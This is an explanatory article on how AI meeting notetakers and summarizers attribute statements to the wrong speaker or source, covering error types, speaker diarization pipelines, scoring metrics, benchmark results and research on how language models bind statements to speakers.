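# How AI summarizers should signal uncertainty about who said what

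## Attribution in summaries of mixed inputs

An AI summarizer is a large language model, together with any software around it, that turns a long input into a short account of what matters in it. Many inputs are mixed, meaning that they interleave the words of several speakers, authors or documents. Examples include a meeting recording, an email thread or chat (often with older messages pasted underneath), a folder of documents that may have several authors, and a news article that quotes people who disagree with each other. An attribution is the part of a summary that identifies which speaker or source a statement came from. A misattribution identifies the wrong one, even if the summary gets the statement itself right.

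The most familiar product of this kind is the AI notetaker, which records, transcribes and summarizes conversations. It can deliver a recap and a to-do list to all the participants seconds after an hour-long video call, according to *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026). The to-do list needs names to show who is responsible for each task, but the names are hard to get right. In *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), the better of two systems tested on simulated meetings assigned only about half of the action items correctly from audio alone. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), a trial of a meeting recap system, participants wanted to know who had made a decision and why, and some asked for a link to the video or the full transcript because the recap gave them too little context.

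Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that a missing word loses information, whereas a misattributed word can attach a fact, a preference or a commitment to the wrong person. The reader of a misattributed summary then believes something false about a colleague, rather than just knowing less.

### Two invented examples

Four people meet to plan a product release. Ana and Ben are engineers, Chen works in sales, and Dora manages the project. Ana asks when the security review will be ready, and Ben answers, "I'll have the security review done by Friday." A faithful summary would read "Ben will finish the security review by Friday", but Ben didn't say his own name, so the software has to identify him from his voice or the surrounding conversation.

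The other example involves only email. After a service outage, the vendor emails a manager at a customer company and blames the company for the outage. The manager forwards the email to colleagues with the line "See below." The summary reads, "The manager says that the customer caused the outage." It reports the vendor's claim accurately but attributes it to the manager, who expressed no view. A colleague who reads only the summary will take it for an admission of fault by the company.

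### Four errors

A summarizer can swap the source of a statement for another one, merge two sources, drop the attribution so that a claim becomes plain fact, or invent a source. Each error would read like this in the two examples:

| Error | Meeting | Forwarded email |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped source | "Ana will finish the security review by Friday." | "The manager says that the customer caused the outage." |
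| Merged sources | "Ana and Ben agreed to finish the review by Friday." | "The manager and the vendor both blame the customer." |
| Dropped attribution | "The security review will be ready by Friday." | "The customer caused the outage." |
| Invented source | "The compliance team confirmed the Friday date." | "An outside investigator found the customer at fault." |

In a swap, the person and the statement are both real, but the summary links them wrongly. This is hard to catch by searching the input, because both the name and the claim appear there. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call this speaker misattribution in *DIAL-SUMMER*, a classification of errors in dialogue summaries. In their example, a person tells a chatbot that a recipe sounds very yummy, and the summary attributes the opinion to the chatbot.

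Merging is a particular hazard when the input documents partly repeat one another. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) writes that language models tend to remove the repetition silently, hide disagreement and credit a single best document for what several support. Guan also gives an example of how different claims can be merged. Software often compares statements by converting them to numbers that reflect their meaning, and by that measure "30 killed" and "47 killed" are close. A summarizer that merges them will credit one newspaper with the other's figure. With speech, a system can file two people's words under one identity, which Vispute and colleagues call a false merge. A merge is different from a coarser attribution such as "one of the engineers promised the review", which is less specific than naming Ben but still true.

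Ramnath and colleagues call a dropped attribution viewpoint distortion, and note that some other researchers do not count it as an error. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, say, a bank's conversation with a client. That seems right for the meeting. "The security review will be ready by Friday" is enough for Chen, who only needs a date for a customer, but not for Dora, who needs to know whom to ask on Thursday. It is hard to see how dropping the attribution from the vendor's email would help any reader, because the vendor has an interest in the answer and the summary no longer mentions the vendor. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found the same problem in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, when they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. The tools turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an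 uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Even when they wrote that something "is seen as" the case, they did not say who saw it that way.

In an invention, the summarizer either cites a source that is absent from the input, like the compliance team in the table, or credits a real participant with words that nobody said. Hagar and colleagues found several fabricated quotations among the errors they recorded. Because no name would be correct, the sentence has to be removed.

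Older classifications group these errors differently. *What's under the hood* (2024), a study of meeting summaries, uses a single class, "wrong references", for both statements credited to the wrong participant and participants the summary leaves out. Readers may ask about a missing name but have no reason to question a wrong one, so the two errors affect them very differently.

### Three origins of doubt

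Software usually produces a meeting summary in stages. Speech recognition transcribes what was said, and diarization works out who spoke when (*HEAR Who Said What*, 2026). Diarization splits the recording into stretches of speech and groups them by speaker, but alone it yields only tags such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Bussewitz reports that many notetakers assign these tags by computing a voiceprint, an acoustic signature of each voice. A further step matches the tags to names, and the language model then writes its summary from the labelled transcript. Kuhn's *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) reviews the same arrangement in AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Each stage there works from the previous stage's output, without access to the encounter itself, so an early mistake can carry through to the finished note.

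Doubt about a name can therefore have three origins.

**The input is ambiguous.** Ana and Ben have similar voices, sit far from the microphone and talk over each other. A careful human listener who had not been in the room could not tell them apart either. The email example becomes ambiguous in the same way if a mail program strips out the sender lines and leaves the manager's note and the vendor's paragraphs as one block of text. In a test reported in *Voices as Handles* (2026), a language model read transcripts of 120 conversations that kept the turns in order but had no speaker labels, and estimated how many people took part. It was exactly right for about 34% of them and within one person for 72%. These results support the paper's claim that words alone retain clues to who is speaking, but a reader who can't tell whether three or four people were talking can't reliably say which of them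 promised the review.

A summary can misattribute a statement because an earlier system labelled the input wrongly. For example, a recording may be clear, but the diarization software groups Ben's sentence with Ana's speech, so the transcript puts Ana's name beside it. A summarizer that follows the transcript faithfully will then attribute the sentence to Ana. Similarly, a program that imports email may record the person who forwarded a message as the author of the forwarded text.

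**The summarizer misread a correct label.** The transcript attributes the sentence to Ben, but the summary attributes it to Ana. The email threads in *EmailSum* (2021) showed the sender's name before each message, but the summarization models of the time often failed to identify the roles of sender and receiver, or "who does what to whom".

All three can produce the same sentence, "Ana will finish the security review by Friday", and the reader can't tell from it what went wrong. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who use an AI scribe. The clinicians described mistakes that included a draft assigning a spouse's transplant status to the patient. The diarization may have confused two voices, or the language model may have confused two people whom the transcript kept apart, but the draft looks the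 same in both cases.

How to check who spoke depends on where the error arose. If the summarizer misread a label, the transcript shows the correct speaker. If the label itself is wrong, the recording may help, and the diarization software may have detected problems that were left out of the transcript. If the recording is also ambiguous, someone has to ask Ana or Ben.

### Confidence, calibration and hedges

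Confidence is a system's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a given label or attribution is right. An attribution in a summary depends on both the speaker label and how the summarizer carries it over, so errors in either step add uncertainty. Suppose a speaker label has a 0.8 chance of being right, and the summarizer carries any label correctly into the summary 95% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the name in the summary has about a 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 chance of being right, ignoring rare cases where one mistake cancels the other. A summarizer that considered only its own reading of the transcript would estimate 0.95.

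Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system gives a hundred attributions a confidence of 0.7 and about seventy are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are right, it is overconfident. Nobody can check this on a single sentence, because Ben either made the promise or he didn't. Good calibration also doesn't make a system useful. A system that picked among the four names at random, with a stated confidence of 0.25 each time, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help Dora.

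A hedge, a word or phrase that expresses doubt such as "probably" or "appears to", is one of several ways to mark an uncertain attribution. Its position determines what is in doubt. "Ben will probably finish the review by Friday" casts doubt on the date, while "Someone, probably Ben, promised the review by Friday" casts doubt on who made the promise. The people in a mixed input also hedge, and a summarizer can lose their hedges. One doctor complained to Guo and colleagues, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." The AI had dropped the doctor's own doubt about a diagnosis. A summary may have to convey both the speaker's doubt about the world and the summarizer's doubt about who was speaking, and ordinary English has the same few words for both.

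### Why fluent prose hides the problem

In conversation, "I" refers to whoever is talking, and the people in the room can see who that is. A summary is in the third person, and Ramnath and colleagues trace a group of errors peculiar to dialogue summaries to this change of viewpoint. When someone says "I'll finish the security review by Friday", the summarizer has to replace "I". It can write "someone", make the review the subject and drop the attribution, or name a person. If it chooses a name, "Ana will finish the security review by Friday" reads the same whether the evidence for Ana was overwhelming or barely better than a coin toss.

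Attribution errors are harder to notice in prose than in a labelled transcript, where the name is separate from the words and a reader might suspect a mismatch. Kuhn notes that these errors can be hard to detect in clinical notes because the note may read naturally after its meaning has changed, as when a clinician's question becomes a fact reported by the patient, or a relative's illness becomes part of the patient's own history.

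A sentence can also read smoothly but leave unclear who said what. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) discuss a news summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit. Only the second reading fits the article.

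Automatic checks are a weak safeguard against misattribution. Koupaee and colleagues report that fluent text often fools language models that judge summaries. Older measures, which score the similarity between two texts, can almost entirely miss a swap of two speakers' views. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) show this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. They scored several summaries with BERTScore, which gives higher scores to texts closer in meaning. A faithful summary got 0.79, and one that reversed John's and Paul's opinions got 0.72, which was higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase.

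### A remark about a medication

In an office, the harm a wrong name does depends on how people use the summary. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation-as-Search* that organizations increasingly treat meeting assistants' answers as authoritative records, so one misattributed commitment can spread through later decisions. For example, Dora might read that Ana will finish the review, plan around it, and learn on Friday that Ana was waiting for Ben to do it.

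Attributing a remark to the wrong speaker can change its meaning even when speech recognition gets every word right. *Investigating Confidence Estimation Measures for Speaker Diarization* (Chowdhury, Misra and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of someone at a medical visit saying they would like to try a certain medication to see if it helps. If the patient says this, it is a suggestion that the doctor may accept or decline, but if the doctor says it, it is part of the plan of care and someone has to act on it. With the wrong speaker label, the notes can record a patient's wish as a treatment decision that no doctor made, or a doctor's decision as a patient's suggestion, so that nobody writes the prescription. The paper suggests that software may need to ask the user to confirm such an item when its confidence in the speaker is low.

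## Turning a recording into speaker labels

Most notetakers add speaker labels before the language model receives the transcript, so a mistake about who asked for a medication or promised a security review is often already in the transcript.

### From sound to a numbered speaker

The older and still common design splits the work into separate steps. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) calls this design modular.

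The software begins by marking which parts of the recording contain speech. It may miss a quiet person at the far end of the table or mistake a television for a participant. If it misses Ben's answer, the speech recognizer may still transcribe his words, but they will have no speaker label.

The software then cuts the speech into segments that should each contain one voice. Short replies are easy to lose at this step. *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (Marie, Bertin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital consultation. An anesthesiologist asks whether the patient has any thyroid problems, and the patient says "non". The answer lasts less than a tenth of a second according to the timestamps, and the software gave it the same label as the question, so the anesthesiologist appeared to answer for the patient.

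Overlapping speech causes trouble for the same reason, since a segment in which Ana and Ben both talk has no single right label. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two rounds of the CHiME challenges, competitions in transcribing conversations picked up by distant microphones. In the evaluation recordings, people talked over each other for about 30% of the time in office meetings and 14% in one-to-one interviews. Some of this overlap is only a listener saying "mm-hmm" or "yeah", but a "yeah" is a commitment if Dora has just asked who can take the review.

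A neural network next converts each segment into a voice embedding, a list of numbers that should be close for two segments from the same person and far apart for different people. But people with similar voices get similar numbers, and the numbers also reflect things other than the voice. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of home health visits, points out that a person who moves relative to the microphone can sound like someone new. *Anuvani-Diarization* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) adds that pitch and timing carry linguistic as well as personal information, so software trained mostly on English has to tell a change of speaker from a change of language.

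Labeling speakers is harder when a single microphone records the whole room. When everyone wears a headset, the channel is nearly enough to identify the speaker. A table microphone picks up every voice on one channel, along with echoes and background noise. Its position also affects how clear the speech is. In the interviews that Cornell and colleagues analyzed, the clearest and least clear of ten recording devices in the room typically differed by about 10 decibels.

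Clustering then groups the embeddings, ideally with one cluster per person. The software usually has to work out how many people there are. If it finds too many, it splits one person across two labels, and if it finds too few, it merges two people under one. A split does little harm if both labels later get the same name. A merge of Ana and Ben is worse, because any name attached to the shared label will be wrong for one of them. Cornell and colleagues stress that an early miscount leads to more errors later, because the best CHiME systems made a second pass through the recording to look for each speaker found in the first.

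The speaker segments still contain no words, so the software has to match them with the output of speech recognition, which runs separately and produces words with times. Chen and colleagues assigned each word to the segment in which it started, and labelled a word "Unknown" if it fell outside every segment. If a boundary is slightly off, the first or last word of a turn is assigned to the neighboring segment. In their recordings, joining the two outputs raised the share of speech attributed to the wrong speaker from 7.9% to 9.6%.

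Finally, the system has to match "Speaker 2" to Ben. A company may have a stored voiceprint for him, or somebody may address him by name. Chen and colleagues had language models infer identities from the transcript. In one home visit, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the speakers as a physical therapist, the patient and the patient's son. In another example, it described a fourth speaker as an unidentified helper or family member, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote "Pharmacist". An error at this step is unusually damaging because it affects every line under the label. If the software swaps Ana's and Ben's names, all of each person's promises will be attributed to the other, even if the diarization is perfect.

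### Predicting all the speakers at once

End-to-end models replace most of these steps with one neural network that predicts which of several possible speakers are talking at each moment of the recording. Unlike a chain of steps that gives each segment one label, the network can represent overlapping speech by marking two speakers as active at once.

These models are limited in how many speakers and how long a recording they can handle. Sortformer, an end-to-end model from NVIDIA, handles at most four speakers. Its memory use grows so fast with recording length that Lanzendörfer and colleagues had to cut recordings into 12-minute pieces to run the first version on their hardware. After a cut, the same person may be labeled "Speaker 1" in one piece and "Speaker 3" in the next.

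Hybrid systems such as DiariZen run an end-to-end model on short chunks, then cluster voice embeddings to match speakers across chunks. They handle overlap better than a purely modular system and can process long meetings, but a clustering error can still split one speaker into two or merge two into one.

### Measuring errors in seconds

The standard score for diarization is the diarization error rate (DER):

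DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) ÷ total reference speech time

The reference is a version that humans have labelled or checked. Where two people overlap, the time counts once for each of them.

Suppose a meeting contains 600 seconds of speech. The system misses 30 seconds, reports 20 seconds of speech where there was none, and assigns 40 seconds to the wrong speaker. Its diarization error rate (DER) is (30 + 20 + 40) ÷ 600 = 15%, but misattributed speech accounts for only 6.7 percentage points of that. Another system could miss 90 seconds and misattribute nothing, and its DER would also be 15%. A summary based on the second system's labels might leave out a decision, but the labels would not cause it to attribute one to the wrong person.

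DER has two more limits as a guide to attribution. It weights errors by duration, so Ben's promise, at about three seconds, makes up half a percent of the meeting however much Dora depends on it. It also ignores names, because the scoring software pairs the system's labels with the real speakers in whatever way gives the lowest DER. A system can therefore have a DER of zero and still call Ben "Ana" throughout.

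### Measuring errors in words

Researchers also score the words in the transcript, since a summarizer works from them. Word error rate (WER) is the number of words a system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. It doesn't measure whether words are assigned to the right speaker. A variant called cpWER joins all the words under each speaker label, finds the pairing of labels with real speakers that gives the fewest errors, and reports the overall error rate for that pairing.

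von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2023), in *MeetEval*, added a check on time, which gives the time-constrained minimum-permutation word error rate, or tcpWER. A transcribed word can match a reference word only if they overlap in time or the gap between them is below a set limit. In CHiME-8 the limit was 5 seconds. Without such a rule, a "the" from the third minute could match a "the" from the fiftieth. The organizers of DISPLACE-M, a recent challenge on frontline health conversations, also used tcpWER to score transcripts, as *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) explains.

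These scores can count a misattributed word twice. Suppose the planning meeting has 200 words and the system gets every word right but puts Ben's eight-word promise, "I'll have the security review done by Friday", under Ana's label. WER is zero, but tcpWER counts eight words missing from Ben's speech and eight extra words in Ana's, for 16 errors and a score of 8%.

Halving the score does not reliably undo the doubling. In *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) point out that scoring finds the smallest number of errors, so it combines a deletion and an insertion into one substitution where it can. If Ana and Ben each say eight different words at about the same time and the system swaps their words, the 16 misattributed words produce 16 errors instead of 32. They propose a companion score that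 first moves misplaced speech to the speaker who fits best. The difference between cpWER and this score shows how many errors came from confusing speakers.

A more direct measure is the share of matched words assigned to the wrong speaker, often called the word diarization error rate. In the example it is 8 ÷ 200 = 4%. This rate is more useful than tcpWER for predicting misattribution in summaries. Cornell and colleagues found that tcpWER can correlate only weakly with the quality of meeting summaries.

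### How accurate current systems are

In October 2026, Fernandes and Choudhary compared their own system, Anuvani-Diarization, with nine others on 1,164 recordings in the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The recordings, about 108 hours of meetings and online video, had between two and nine speakers each. The four strongest systems had similar error rates:

| System | DER | DER after joining segments across short pauses |
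|---|---|---|
| Anuvani-Diarization | 17.11% | 15.21% |
| pyannoteAI Precision-2 | 17.58% | 15.55% |
| DiariZen | 18.31% | 15.40% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-3-Diarization | 18.71% | 14.58% |

The last column shows how the convention for marking pauses affects the scores. The human transcribers treated a sentence with a brief pause in it as one utterance, but the systems ended a segment at the pause, so the scoring counted the pause as missed speech. Joining segments from the same speaker across pauses of up to about a second reduced DER by 1.9 to 4.1 points and moved NVIDIA's system from fourth place to first. The new order isn't a fair ranking either, because the pause length was chosen on the benchmark itself. On three other benchmarks, whose references mark pauses more finely, the same change raised DER by 0.7 to 6.0 points.

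These differences have almost nothing to do with who was speaking. In another experiment, training a component to copy the pause conventions of Indian telephone transcripts, which differ from the benchmark's, raised DER from 17.1% to 22.7%. But subtracting the reported missed and false speech leaves 4.7% of speech time with the wrong speaker before the change and 4.6% after it. The best system's misattribution rate on these recordings is therefore closer to 5% than to 17%.

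Lanzendörfer and colleagues reported lower figures in 2025, when they tested five systems on 197 hours of audio in five languages. The average DER was 11.2% for the commercial PyannoteAI and 13.3% for the open-source DiariZen. The 2025 test used different recordings and ignored errors within a quarter of a second of a boundary, which the Indian comparison counted, so the lower figures don't show that diarization has become worse since. Missed speech was the largest source of error, followed by confusion between speakers. The missed pieces lasted about 350 milliseconds on average and mostly came from imprecise starts and ends of longer turns, which affect a summary very little.

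Results varied widely with the recording. PyannoteAI's DER was 6.6% in English and 14.3% in Spanish. It was 9.9% with two speakers and 6.6% with five or more, probably because most of the two-speaker recordings came from phone calls, while most of those with five or more came from broadcasts and public events, where people seldom talk over each other. The Sortformer models, which can label at most four speakers, had DERs of about 23% or more on recordings with five or more.

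*Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (Li, Tian and Watanabe, 2026) collects published results on several sets of business meeting recordings. On AMI, a widely used set of English meetings, the lowest DER was 11.0%, from an end-to-end model trained on more than 80,000 hours of simulated conversation. The popular open-source system pyannote 3.1 had 18.8%. On a set of Mandarin meetings, the same systems had 11.4% and 24.4%. The microphones and training data differed between studies, so small differences mean little, but a buyer who knows only that a notetaker "uses diarization" could be getting twice the error rate of the best systems.

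### Correcting labels from the text

A language model can sometimes correct a speaker label by reading the conversation. If a transcript shows Ana asking when the review will be ready and then immediately promising to finish it, somebody else probably gave the answer.

Software can also identify speakers from patterns of language use in a transcript, without any audio. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) found that such software did at least as well on automatic transcripts as on human ones, despite the transcription errors. This may be because the recognizer's mistakes carry traces of the speaker. But these patterns emerge over many sentences, so eight words about a security review reveal few of them.

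Chen and colleagues combined text with voice. Their system compares each segment with the ten most similar-sounding segments in the same recording and takes the majority label. If that label differs from the original, a language model predicts the speaker from the surrounding lines and the pauses between them. The prediction counts as one of three votes, but only if the model is highly confident. Separately, the language model reads the whole transcript and merges labels that seem to belong to one person.

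On ten home health visits, this reduced DER from 23.1% to 16.2% with GPT-4.1, and the share of speech given to the wrong speaker from 9.6% to 2.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from merging labels:

| Use of GPT-4.1 | Speech given to the wrong speaker |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Its answer replaces every doubtful label | 8.5% |
| Its answer is one of three votes | 7.9% |
| It merges labels that belong to one person | 3.3% |

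The first row is lower than 9.6% because the system had already rerun speech recognition on segments that didn't line up. GPT-4.1 could identify that two labels belonged to the same patient, but it was little help in deciding who spoke a particular doubtful line, which is the problem with Ben's promise.

Language models have more trouble correcting speaker labels in meetings than in medical visits, where the clinician and the patient say very different things. When correcting pyannote's labels for the AMI meetings, GPT-4.1 reduced the share of speech given to the wrong speaker from 6.5% to 6.0%, but Qwen3-8B increased it to 7.5%. Chen and colleagues think this is because the participants are similar, since several may be developers. Ana and Ben, both engineers, would be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

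Marie and colleagues also had mixed results with a larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which alternated between correcting speaker labels and correcting words. In 18 follow-up calls with patients after suicide attempts, words transcribed correctly but assigned to the wrong speaker fell from 12.7% of all words to 9.6%. In ten consultations before brain surgery, they rose slightly, from about 10.4% to 11.1%. In one of these consultations, the model correctly reassigned the "non" about thyroid problems to the patient, but it evidently made enough new mistakes elsewhere to cancel such gains.

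Those new mistakes may be harder to spot than the old ones, because correction from text removes errors that a careful reader would notice and can add others that seem plausible. Suppose Ana asks when the review will be ready, gets no answer, and says, "I'll have the security review done by Friday." The diarization software correctly labels the sentence as hers, but with low confidence. A language model then reassigns it to Ben because it looks like an answer to Ana's question. The transcript now reads more naturally, and nothing in it shows that the voice matched Ana's.

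A pipeline can limit this damage by keeping the original label and a record of the disagreement. Later steps could use them to estimate confidence or to choose which lines to show participants for correction.

### Models that listen directly

Some newer models take in the audio itself and write the words and speaker labels together. In *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMs*, Aronowitz, Kons and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite-speech model to do this. During training, each label contained a speaker number and a code for a group of similar voices, which pushed the model to use how people sound. On AMI meetings recorded with one distant microphone, the model assigned 7.8% of matched words to the wrong speaker, compared with 13.7% to 23.4% for three conventional pipelines. On broadcast news, one of the pipelines was slightly better.

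That is a large improvement for meetings, but the clips lasted two minutes at most, and the researchers removed short replies, such as "uh-huh", from the transcripts when they were spoken entirely over someone else. Real meetings have longer stretches of talk and many such replies.

Li and colleagues trained a speech language model with 1.7 billion parameters to list who spoke and when, without transcribing the words, and ran it on full AMI meeting recordings in 30-second windows. The raw DER was 66.3%, of which speaker confusion accounted for 48.7 points. The model processed each window separately, so "speaker 1" could be a different person in each one. When the researchers added conventional clustering, which compares voices across the meeting, confusion fell to 6.9 points and DER to 24.4%. A model that seems able to tell speakers apart in a short demonstration may therefore still need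 clustering to follow them for an hour.

Overlap remained difficult even then. DER was 46.0% where several people were speaking, compared with 12.3% where only one was. Most of the error during overlap came from the model missing one of the voices. The recordings were a mix of headset microphones, which is easier to label than audio from a single device on a table. Adding simulated conversations to the training data reduced the overall DER to 22.1%, about twice that of the best specialized system.

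Other researchers skip the labels and ask models questions that depend on knowing who spoke. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, October 2025) contains 12,873 such questions, based on excerpts about one to three minutes long from meetings, dinner parties, a television series and other dialogues. In one task, the model has to give a fact from the conversation. In the other, it has to decide whether two statements came from the same person and answer true or false.

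Models of the time could often answer factual questions but not same-speaker questions. Given a perfect transcript with correct speaker labels, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.8% of the factual questions correctly but only 57.9% of the same-speaker questions. No system reached 70% on the same-speaker questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given audio for a sample of 100 items, scored 51% and 54%, little better than chance. Hearing was only part of the problem, because errors persisted even when the transcript stated who had said what.

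By August 2026 the best models had improved a great deal. *HEAR Who Said What* reports tests of 20 models on about 2,400 five-option multiple-choice questions about real conversations. The clips averaged 93 seconds and four speakers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, matched a quoted sentence to the right voice 94.1% of the time, but counted the speakers in a clip correctly only 68.4% of the time. Most open models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. Overlapping speech lowered the scores of all six leading models tested for this effect.

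For some questions, the researchers made a second version of the clip in which another participant's cloned voice spoke a key sentence. The words stayed the same but the correct answer changed, so a model that ignored the voices would get at least one version wrong. When asked which sentences came from the same person, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2% by the ordinary count but got both versions right in only 47.6% of pairs. Much of its apparent skill at recognizing speakers came from judging who was likely to say what.

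Training can reduce this habit. The researchers trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on clips with swapped voices and rewarded it for writing an accurate speaker-labelled transcript before answering. It got 70.8% of the same pairs right, well ahead of Gemini, but averaged lower over the whole benchmark (67.1% against Gemini's 88.8%). Without the swapped voices in training, its accuracy on all kinds of paired questions dropped from 60% to 43%.

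In ordinary conversation, guessing the speaker from the meaning usually works, because people mostly say what others expect of them. It fails when someone says something out of character. If Chen from sales offers to handle part of the security review, a model that relies on plausibility will tend to attribute the offer to an engineer, and Dora will miss a commitment she could not have guessed.

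## How language models misassign statements in conversations

A summary can misattribute a statement even when every speaker label in the transcript is right. Written chats provide the clearest evidence, because the chat software labels each message, so nobody has to identify speakers by voice.

### Errors that remain when the labels are correct

For DIAL-SUMMER, published in February 2026, Ramnath and colleagues took 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant from a public dataset, with each turn labeled "Human" or "Assistant". They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to summarize each conversation in a paragraph that was faithful and covered all the key topics. Two annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error. The researchers settled the annotators' disagreements and discarded eight poor items, which left 192.

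At most 24% of the summaries swapped the speakers or referred to the wrong one. This figure covers summaries with any false detail about speakers or turns, including those that gave the turns in the wrong order.

Most misattributions fell in the middle of the summary. By the paper's definition, the middle is often the largest part (three sentences out of five, for example), so some clustering there would happen by chance. But claims without an attribution tended to come at the start, where people explain why they are asking, and invented material tended to come at the end, where the summarizer often adds a closing comment.

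Presenting turns out of order can also mislead readers about who was at fault. In one conversation, a person asks for fun morning shows, the assistant suggests three, and the person then explains that they meant talk shows. A summary of the conversation includes this explanation in the original request. It still attributes each statement to the right speaker, but it makes the assistant seem to have ignored what it was told.

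These conversations had only two parties, so there was only one wrong name to give each statement, compared with three in a four-person meeting. However, a newer model than Llama 3.3 would probably make fewer mistakes. The 24% ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how often an office notetaker gets a name wrong.

Other language models were mediocre at spotting the error. Ramnath and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on summaries with the error and its accuracy on summaries without it, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.7%.

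Earlier studies found the same problem in weaker summarizers. *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (Chen and Yang, 2020) reports that 27 of 100 messenger chat summaries written by its best model contained "wrong references", such as linking one person's actions to another speaker. These errors were most common in chats where people referred to each other or to third parties by name or pronoun.

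Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2025) studied longer meetings in *What's Wrong?*. For their dataset, QMSum Mistake, models up to the generation of GPT-3.5 summarized business, academic and parliamentary meetings. Annotators marked 153 of the 200 summaries with a coreference error. This category includes unresolved references and omitted names as well as misattributed statements, so the rate of misattribution was lower than 153 in 200.

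GPT-4 Turbo detected coreference errors with a balanced accuracy of 90.1% when the prompt covered only those errors and it explained its reasoning. When a single prompt asked it to reason about all nine error types in the dataset, it scored 59.2%. Its false alarms tended to come from loosely structured meetings in which several participants said similar things.

### Binding a statement to its speaker

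To write "Ben will finish the security review", a model has to connect the promise with Ben when it reads the transcript and recover the connection when it writes. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an influential account of it. In the paper's main example, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then has to answer which city Bob lives in.

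A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks the members of a pair by adding a "binding ID" to their activations:

activation of "Bob" = numbers for Bob + name marker for pair 2

activation of "Thailand" = numbers for Thailand + country marker for pair 2

When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker belongs to the same pair.

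They tested this on LLaMA 30B by estimating the difference between the two pairs' markers and using it to swap the markers on the countries. The names and countries stayed the same. Accuracy dropped from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model now linked each person to the other person's country. When they also swapped the markers on the names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Adding random numbers instead had almost no effect.

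The model can represent both the person and the statement well and still connect them wrongly, which would explain why a swapped attribution looks so ordinary.

Two pairs are far fewer than a meeting contains. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups of linked words, such as "Ann loves pie". They found that models combine three ways of retrieving a partner:

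- The positional mechanism remembers where the group was in the list, for example second.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. Asked what Ann loves, the model can look for the food that it linked to "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself. The model needs this for "Who loves pie?", because it reads from left to right and had not yet seen "pie" when it processed "Ann".

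A transcript puts the speaker's name before the words, so finding out who promised the review resembles the question about pie.

To separate the three, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In lists of 20, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and its signal spread to neighboring groups. They summarized the combination in a formula that gives each candidate answer *i* a score:

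score(*i*) = positional bump around the remembered place + lexical bonus if *i* is the linked partner + reflexive bonus if *i* is the target of the pointer

The bump is wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 with the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely.

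The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It suggests that when a summary misattributes a statement from the middle of a long discussion, it may credit someone who spoke around the same point. But a model can still answer correctly when its sense of position is blurred, because the other two mechanisms can compensate.

They may compensate less in long texts. With about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened in the small model tested. Positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The average meeting in QMSum Mistake is about 9,000 words long, so a summarizer has to work across similar distances.

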